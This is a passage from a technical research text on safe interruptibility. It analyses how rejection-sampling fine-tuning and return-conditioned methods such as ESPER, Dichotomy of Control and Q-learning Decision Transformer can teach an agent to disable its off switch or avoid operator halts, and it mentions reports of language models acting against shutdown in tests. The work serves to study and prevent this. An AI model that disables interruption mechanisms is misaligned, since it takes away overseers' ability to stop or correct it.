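All of this growth comes from filtering for success. Another commenter pointed out that a model trained on its own episodes, without any information about reward, should not change on average. This is true of the choice at the start of the corridor, where 1% disabling would stay at 1%. It is not true inside the corridor if the log contains executed actions, because the model then learns to imitate the operator's halts. At θ = 0.5, the model's own chance of going forward would halve every round, falling to one in eight after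 three rounds.

### Filtered fine-tuning of language models

Developers of language models now widely use this kind of training, which they call rejection sampling. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best ones with the ordinary next-word loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one of the most common and least documented methods of preference fine-tuning. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) calls it a standard method for training models that act as agents. In programming tasks, for example, developers discard every run whose code fails the tests.

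Developers also use it for reasoning. STaR fine-tunes a model on the explanations it generated that led to correct answers. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical tasks, places such a step between two stages of reinforcement learning. The developers sampled four attempts at each question, filtered them down to about a million examples, and trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on those examples. Starting from a fresh copy does not by itself remove a habit, because the new model can learn it from the examples.

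The theory's assumption that transitions are deterministic fits text very well. When a model writes, its action is the next token, a word or part of a word, and the new state is the old text with that token added. A text therefore cannot succeed because of a lucky transition. Russo proves that in this setting, a model that closely imitates successful texts will succeed nearly as often as exact success conditioning would. If nobody interrupts the model while it writes, θ is 0, and repeated rounds create no incentive to prevent interruptions.

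This assumption fails when an agent uses tools or works with other people. A search engine may return a different page tomorrow, a program may crash, and a colleague may reply late or not at all. *Marathoner* (2026), which presents an agent for very long tasks, collected 40,820 successful runs in environments with network access. A separate teacher model produced the runs, so they were filtered once rather than in a repeated loop. If the teacher tried each task once with each of the three agent programs, about a quarter of the runs succeeded, and filtering could have made any habit at most four times as frequent.

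Real stops also differ from interruptions in Orseau and Armstrong's model. An operator may send the agent a message or end its program. Neither replaces a token the agent chose, so every executed action in the record is the one the agent intended. In the training data, the stop therefore resembles the jammed door in the corridor. A stopped run usually leaves its task unfinished, so a filter for success will discard it.

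Other filters can add to the effect. *EvolveSearch* (2025) describes a search agent that alternates between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on its high-reward runs. When several runs answer the same question, the developers keep the one with the most tool calls. A run that someone stopped early would tend to have fewer calls, so this rule would also favour uninterrupted runs.

Slinko and colleagues propose a finer filter, which might weaken the effect. They keep failed runs, have a second language model rate each step, and train only on the steps rated as correct. Their method raised the share of solved programming tasks by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% for discarding failed runs. They did not study interruptions, but such a filter could keep the sound steps from before a run was stopped, including a decision to leave an off switch alone.

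*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) gives a small example of how habits pass through a filter. The developers trained a conversational agent on its own successful runs. To make it talk less before its final answer, they included a filter with a 120-word limit. The median fell only from 101 words to 97, because most of the surviving runs were close to the limit and the model copied them. Their procedure had two rounds. Under the corridor formula, two rounds would raise the rate of disabling from 1% to 3.9% when θ = 0.5 and to 1.02% when θ = 0.01, so filtered fine-tuning alone would need frequent interruptions to cause a noticeable change. Reinforcement learning before or after it can continue the same selection over many more updates.

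Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that some language models act against shutdown in tests, but these findings do not isolate the training method.

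## Changes to the method that restore or remove indifference

Researchers have modified return conditioning mainly because the original method treats lucky episodes as good ones and cannot combine the best parts of different episodes. Most corrections change the label on each recorded step. Interruptions affect the model through that label, so a correction can also make the model more or less interruptible. Methods that average over chance outcomes lead the model to disable the off switch if the log records intended actions. Methods that use learned values keep the model from disabling the switch if those values assume that the agent, not the operator, chooses the next action. The papers do not study interruptions, so the corridor results here are derived from their published objectives.

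### Averaging over luck with ESPER

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a gambling task with one decision and three actions. The first action always earns 1. The second earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its losses, and the third averages even less. The recorded agent chose all three equally often, so two-thirds of the episodes that earned 1 contain the first action and one-third contain the second. A return-conditioned model with a target of 1 chooses the two actions in these proportions and earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average, however much data it has.

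Selecting episodes by their return removes those in which a gamble failed, so the gamble always succeeds in the episodes that remain. Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably reach an outcome only if, given the earlier states and actions, knowing the outcome does not help predict the states along the way. A return that depends on luck does not meet this condition.

Their algorithm, ESPER, replaces the return with a label that passes the test. It works in three phases:

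1. A network reads each recorded episode and assigns it to a cluster. Training favours clusters that help a second network to predict the agent's actions, and penalizes clusters that help a third network to predict the next state. A cluster can therefore describe how the agent behaved, but not how lucky it was.
2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains on the same episodes, with the cluster's average return in place of the actual one.

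In the gambling task, won and lost gambles now share the label −2.5, and only the safe action has the label 1. ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0 there, while the Decision Transformer earned −0.02. Paster and colleagues also tested the methods on Connect Four, against an opponent that plays perfectly except that it neglects the rightmost column 20% of the time. ESPER scored 0.99, the Decision Transformer 0.80 and conservative Q-learning 0.61. In a simplified version of the game 2048, their scores were 0.81, 0.57 and 0.70, in the same order. The Decision Transformer did as well in 2048 with 5% of the 5 million recorded steps as with all of them.

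Suppose the corridor log records intended actions. Every trip with a working switch then contains "go" and "forward", so the trips that earned 10 and those that earned 0 appear to differ only by luck. These trips share a cluster with the label 10 × (1 − θ), which is 5 at θ = 0.5. Episodes with a disabled switch have the label 9, so a user who asks for the highest label gets a model that always disables the switch. An ordinary return-conditioned model trained on the same log is a worse learner but more interruptible here. It is trained on the lucky trips' actual return of 10, so it leaves the switch alone when given that target.

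With executed actions, the result reverses, because "forward" and "halt" are now different behaviours, each with a deterministic outcome. Paster and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment the penalty on predicting states has no effect, so the best clustering gives every episode its own cluster and its own return. ESPER is then equivalent to ordinary return conditioning. The highest label in the corridor is 10, so the model goes forward.

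Unlike ordinary return conditioning, ESPER can also distinguish an operator from a jammed door if the log records executed actions. A jammed door doesn't change the executed action, so the label for "go" is 5 and the model rightly gives up reward to repair the door. If the corridor task includes a gamble that returns 10 once in a hundred attempts, the same averaging gives it the label 0.1. With a target of 10, the ESPER model never gambles, whereas an ordinary return-conditioned model gambled in 11% of episodes at θ = 0.99.

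ESPER cannot restore indifference when disabling interruptions does not lower the return. A warehouse robot that bolts the door and one that was lucky with the weather both get a return of 1, so ESPER gives them the same label. The model then bolts the door 18% of the time, the same rate as an ordinary return-conditioned model.

### Dichotomy of Control

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, pursue the same aim without returns as labels. They condition the model on a latent variable z, a learned code for how the episode continues. Training minimizes

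−log π(a_t | earlier steps, s_t, z)

on the condition that z carries no information about the next reward or the next state beyond what the earlier steps, the present state and the action already provide. The code may therefore reveal what the agent will do, but not how the environment will respond. A further network estimates the average return for each code. At run time, the program draws many codes, picks the one with the highest estimate and gives it to the model, so the user doesn't have to choose a target.

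Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting model is consistent, meaning the return predicted for a code equals the average return the model earns with it. The proof assumes that training is exact and that the environment behaves as it did in the data. If the log records intended actions, the second assumption fails once the operator leaves. The predicted return for "go" is 5, although "go" would now earn 10, so the program picks the code for disabling the switch, which has a predicted return of 9.

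With executed actions, the codes for completed, halted and disabling trips predict 10, 0 and 9, and the model goes forward without disabling the switch. Consistency alone does not guarantee this result. If training produced a single code for all trips with a working switch, that code would predict 5. A model given this code would halt on half of its visits and earn 5 on average, so it would be consistent, but the program would still choose to disable the switch because 9 is more than 5. Training separates halted trips from completed ones because the loss for predicting actions is lower when the code reveals whether "forward" or "halt" comes next.

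The separation also matters when the environment is random. Suppose "enter" leads to an easy or a hard branch with equal probability. Going forward earns 10 on the easy branch and 6 on the hard one, so "enter" is worth 8 without halts, while an alternative always earns 7. The operator halts half of the trips on the hard branch, and the halted trips earn 0. One code can stand for going forward on both branches, worth 8, and another for going forward on the easy branch and halting on the hard one, worth 5. To keep the codes from revealing the branch, training has to divide the easy trips evenly between them. The model then enters, as Q-learning would. If a single code covers all of these trips, it is worth 6.5 and the model takes the alternative.

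The program also has to draw the right code. If it draws each code with the same frequency as in the data, then at θ = 0.99 only 0.9% of draws produce the code for an uninterrupted trip. If it makes a hundred draws, there is a 40% chance that none of them produces that code, in which case the model disables the switch.

In experiments on the two-action problem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, where the recorded agent seldom chose the better action, Dichotomy of Control found that action at every frequency tested. Return conditioning again chose each action half of the time. On a simulated frozen lake, where the agent often slips sideways, Dichotomy of Control kept a reasonable score even when 70% of the recorded actions were random. At that level of randomness, the Decision Transformer did hardly better than plain imitation.

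The tests with simulated robots resemble interruptions more closely. Yang and colleagues added noise to the agent's actions before the simulator executed them, and treated the noise as part of the environment. Dichotomy of Control generally beat the Decision Transformer, most clearly on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. If a log records the agent's intended actions, an operator's override has the same form as this noise. These tests therefore favor models that allow for changes to their actions, even though a safely interruptible agent should not allow for changes made by an operator.

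### Replacing returns with learned values

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, train a value learner first and use it to correct the labels. They start from the end of each episode and work backwards, setting

R_{t−1} = r_{t−1} + max(R_t, V(s_t))

where V(s_t) is the learned value of the next state. The values come from conservative Q-learning, which aims to underestimate. If a value nevertheless exceeds the recorded return, Yamagata and colleagues take it to be closer to the truth and replace the return. They then train an ordinary Decision Transformer on the new labels. In a small grid task, they recorded 100 episodes of random actions and removed those that came close to the optimum. The Decision Transformer scored 15.9 on this data, conservative Q-learning 40.0 and the combined method 42.2.

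With executed actions and exact values, the corridor's value is 10. A halted trip then gives "go" the label 0 + max(0, 10) = 10, the same as a completed trip. "Halt" keeps the label 0 because the episode ends there, and disabling the switch keeps the label 9. With a target of 10, the model goes forward, as before. The new labels help when the target is "at least 9", because every recorded choice at the start now qualifies. For every θ below 1, the model then disables the switch in 10% of episodes, the same rate as the recorded agent. With the original labels, it did so in 18% of episodes at θ = 0.5 and in 92% at θ = 0.99.

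Relabeling also reduces the data needed for a long task. In the earlier packing example, only about one episode in 170 earned the full 100. After relabeling, every episode in which the robot packed the first item has the label 100 at that step.

The labels are independent of θ because V averages over the actions that the learned policy would take, much like the target in Safe Sarsa. If V instead included the operator's actions, the corridor would be worth 5 at θ = 0.5. Halted trips would then give "go" the label 5, and the model would again disable the switch 18% of the time when conditioned on "at least 9". The maximum in the relabeling formula does not make the labels independent of θ. It compares a recorded return with a learned value and does not range over actions.

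The same happens if the log records intended actions. "Forward" then averages 5, so the maximum over actions is no higher than 5. But completed trips keep the label 10, because the formula never lowers a return. With a target of 10, the model therefore leaves the switch alone where ESPER would disable it. It would also fail to repair a jammed door.

Conservative values can undo the benefit when interruptions are frequent. The objective that Yamagata and colleagues use lowers the value of an action, in a table of values, by

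α × (μ/β − 1)

where μ is the action's probability under the learned policy, β is its share of the recorded actions in that state, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For "forward" in the corridor, μ is 1 and β is 1 − θ. With α = 0.1, the corridor's value is 9.9 at θ = 0.5, but only 8.1 at θ = 0.95. Halted trips then no longer count as "at least 9", and the model disables the switch 69% of the time.

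A learned value can also include the effect of interruptions from the outset. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic to predict the mean and spread of the recorded returns after each action, without bootstrapping. The critic then pulls the model towards actions whose mean return is close to the target, measured in units of the spread. In the corridor at θ = 0.5, the mean for "go" is 5 even when the data record executed actions. At a target of 10, the pull still favours "go" because its returns have a spread of 5, which puts the target only one unit away, whereas disabling the switch always gives 9 and so has no spread. At θ = 0.99, the target is about ten units away from the mean for "go", and the critic pulls the model towards disabling the switch if it estimates a spread of more than about 0.1 for that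 action.

### Aiming for the best recorded return

Liu and colleagues replace the user's target with the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state, updated at every step. The user therefore doesn't need to know what return is achievable, and after an interruption the target adjusts to the state in which the operator left the agent, if the data cover that state. In the corridor, the target is 10 and the agent goes forward, if the data contain one uninterrupted trip.

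In large tasks, the method has to estimate this highest return. Liu and colleagues recommend quantile regression, which fits a number that a chosen share α of the recorded returns do not exceed. For deterministic environments in which different actions lead to different returns, they prove that the estimate is exact with enough data if

α > 1 − c/2

where c is a lower bound, over all states, on the probability that the best return follows. In the corridor, c is 0.9 × (1 − θ). At θ = 0.5, any α above 0.775 is enough, but θ = 0.99 requires an α above 0.9955. Liu and colleagues used α = 0.99 for their main comparisons. With that setting and θ = 0.99, the estimate is 9, because 99.1% of episodes earn 9 or less, and the model always disables the switch.

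Their maze experiment shows the same sensitivity. An agent had to combine two kinds of recorded path, only one of which reached the goal. When 10% of the paths reached the goal, α = 0.95 was enough, but when only 1% did, the agent needed α = 0.99.

Some related methods instead use expectile regression, which can set a target return that no episode earned. With α = 0.99 and θ = 0.5, the target at the start of the corridor is about 9.90, so the model's choice depends on how its network generalizes between returns of 9 and 10.

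Liu and colleagues also propose relabeling the data in several passes. Each pass replaces the label of a step with the larger of two sums:

- the step's reward plus the best label found from the next state in the previous pass
- the step's reward plus the new label of the next step in the same episode.

They prove that in a deterministic environment with H steps, H − 1 passes lead to the best policy that the data cover. Like the theorems of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, this result applies to interrupted data if the log records executed actions. In the corridor, one pass gives every "go" the label 10.

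This procedure takes a maximum over recorded outcomes, whereas Q-learning takes a maximum over actions. The two agree in a deterministic environment, but in a random one, a maximum over outcomes removes the influence of chance as well as the operator's. Suppose that in the corridor task with the gamble, every gambler passes through the same intermediate state before the result is known. One gambler in a hundred earned 10 from that state, so one relabeling pass labels every gamble with 10. If the recorded agent gambled in 10% of episodes and disabled the switch in another 10%, a model with a target of 10 gambles in 11% of episodes for every θ. Without relabeling or interruptions, it gambled in about one episode in 800. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail in random environments.

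### A setting that moves between Sarsa and Q-learning

In Yang and Zhang's method, one setting determines whether the learned values include interruptions. They find the next action for their value estimate by giving the model the recorded return-to-go plus a fixed offset.

With an offset of 0, the model receives a target of 0 in the corridor on every halted trip, and it predicts "halt" because only halted trips had that return. "Go" is then worth 5, less than the 9 for disabling the switch, so a very high target makes the model disable it. With an offset of 10, the model receives a target of 10 on the same halted trips and predicts "forward". "Go" is then worth 10 for every θ below 1, so the model does not disable the switch.

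Yang and Zhang prove a general version of this contrast. Without an offset, the values stay close to those of the recorded behaviour, as in Sarsa. With an offset that raises the target above every return in the data, the values converge to the best that the data support, as in Q-learning. Intermediate offsets give values in between. In a test with a simulated running robot, larger offsets generally improved the score, but they keep the offset moderate because large ones can destabilize training. A designer who tunes the offset on such a benchmark has no reason to notice that it also affects interruptibility.

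### Crediting interrupted episodes and ignoring interrupted steps

Armstrong's compensatory rewards (2015) suggest a more direct repair, which is to credit an interrupted episode with the return it would have had without the interruption. In the corridor, a halted trip would have earned 10, so "go" gets the label 10 on every trip. A model with the target "at least 9" then disables the switch in 10% of episodes, regardless of θ. The Q-learning Decision Transformer does much the same, but uses a learned value as the credited return.

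The credit should reach only the steps before the interruption. If it also reaches the interrupted step, "halt" is also labeled 10. At θ = 0.5, a model with a target of 10 would then halt on half of its visits to the corridor when no operator is present.

Errors in the credit also matter, because users usually ask for the highest label. Suppose two routes both earn 10, and the operator interrupts the agent only on route A. If the designer overestimates the lost return and credits halted trips with 12, only route A has labels of 12, so a model asked for 12 always takes the route where the operator intervenes. Underestimating the return makes the model avoid interruption. With a credit of 8 in the corridor, halted trips do not count as "at least 9", and the model again disables the switch 18% of the time at θ = 0.5.

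Another option is to leave interrupted steps out of the loss, so that the model never learns to imitate the operator. This prevents the model from halting by itself, but the steps before an interruption keep their low returns. With the target "at least 9", the model still disables the switch 18% of the time, the same rate as when the interrupted steps are deleted from the record. Unlike deletion, this method keeps the interruption in a Decision Transformer's history, so the model can learn from the record how the agent carried on afterwards. Combining this method with a correct credit yields a model that never halts by itself and disables the switch only as often as the recorded agent did.

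### Interruption labels and costs

A designer could also add a label for interruptions. The effect depends on whether the label describes the current step or the whole episode.

A label for the present step records whether the agent or the operator chose the action, and at run time the user asks for the agent's own actions. The model then always goes forward in the corridor. The label has no effect at the start, where the operator never acts, and without a target return the model disables the switch in 10% of episodes for every θ. But if the operator overrides only bad actions, the agent's own actions left in the log are better than its usual choices. In the earlier example, a robot grips a glass wrongly half of the time. If an operator corrects half of the wrong grips, one in three of the robot's own grips in the log is wrong. The model's policy then depends on the interruptions, though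 an operator may welcome that kind of dependence.

One change is to label each episode as interrupted or uninterrupted. Conditioning on the uninterrupted label selects the same episodes as deleting the interrupted ones. The model disables the switch 18% of the time at θ = 0.5 and 92% of the time at θ = 0.99.

Counting interruptions as a cost leads to the same result. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that receive two targets, one for the return and one for the total remaining cost. With unlimited data, such a model follows the same formula as a return-conditioned model, except that the outcome is a pair of return and cost. If each interruption costs 1, a target cost of 0 selects episodes without interruptions. With no target return, the model therefore disables the switch as often as it does with the episode label.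 Adding a target return of 10 makes the model go, but only because disabling the switch lowers the return. In the warehouse, where bolting the door does not lower the return, a target return of 1 and a target cost of 0 make the robot bolt the door 18% of the time. A target cost of 1 is no better in the corridor, because every episode with that cost contains a halt, so the model would halt by itself.

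Bai and colleagues find that high return and low cost targets alone don't reliably produce good, safe behaviour when the data contain few such episodes, so their method adds a penalty on the expected cost and adjusts its strength during training. If the cost counts interruptions, the penalty strengthens the incentive to prevent them. For example, if the designer allows an average of 0.1 interruptions per episode and the operator halts half of the episodes in which the switch works, a model that disables the switch with probability p has an average cost of 0.5 × (1 − p). It can meet the limit only by disabling the switch in at least 80% of episodes.

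Assigning the cost to disabling the switch has the opposite effect. With a target cost of 0, the model never disables the switch, and this also works for the bolted door. However, the designer has to identify every disabling action in advance. The method also goes beyond indifference, because a safely interruptible agent would press a disabling button on the shortest path to its goal, and this method would prevent that.

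The following table gives the choice at the start of the corridor for θ = 0.5.

| Method | Logged actions | Choice at the start | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return conditioning, target 10 | either | go | an uninterrupted trip in the data, no lucky route to 10 |
| ESPER or Dichotomy of Control, best label or code | intended | disable | labels or codes free of luck |
| ESPER or Dichotomy of Control, best label or code | executed | go | training separates halted from completed trips |
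| Q-learning Decision Transformer, target "at least 9" | intended | disables in 18% | accurate values |
| Q-learning Decision Transformer, target "at least 9" | executed | disables in 10% | a learned value of at least 9 for the corridor |
| Liu and colleagues, best recorded return | either | go | an uninterrupted trip in the data, α high enough |
| Yang and Zhang, very high target, offset 0 | executed | disable | accurate values |
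| Yang and Zhang, very high target, large offset | executed | go | accurate values, data that cover both choices |
| Interrupted steps left out of the loss, target "at least 9" | executed | disables in 18% | a record of which steps the operator chose |
| The same, with credit for the lost return | executed | disables in 10% | a correct estimate of the lost return |
| Episode label "uninterrupted", or interruption cost 0 | either | disables in 18% | a record of every interruption, no target return |
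| Cost 0 for disabling the switch | either | go | a complete list of disabling actions |
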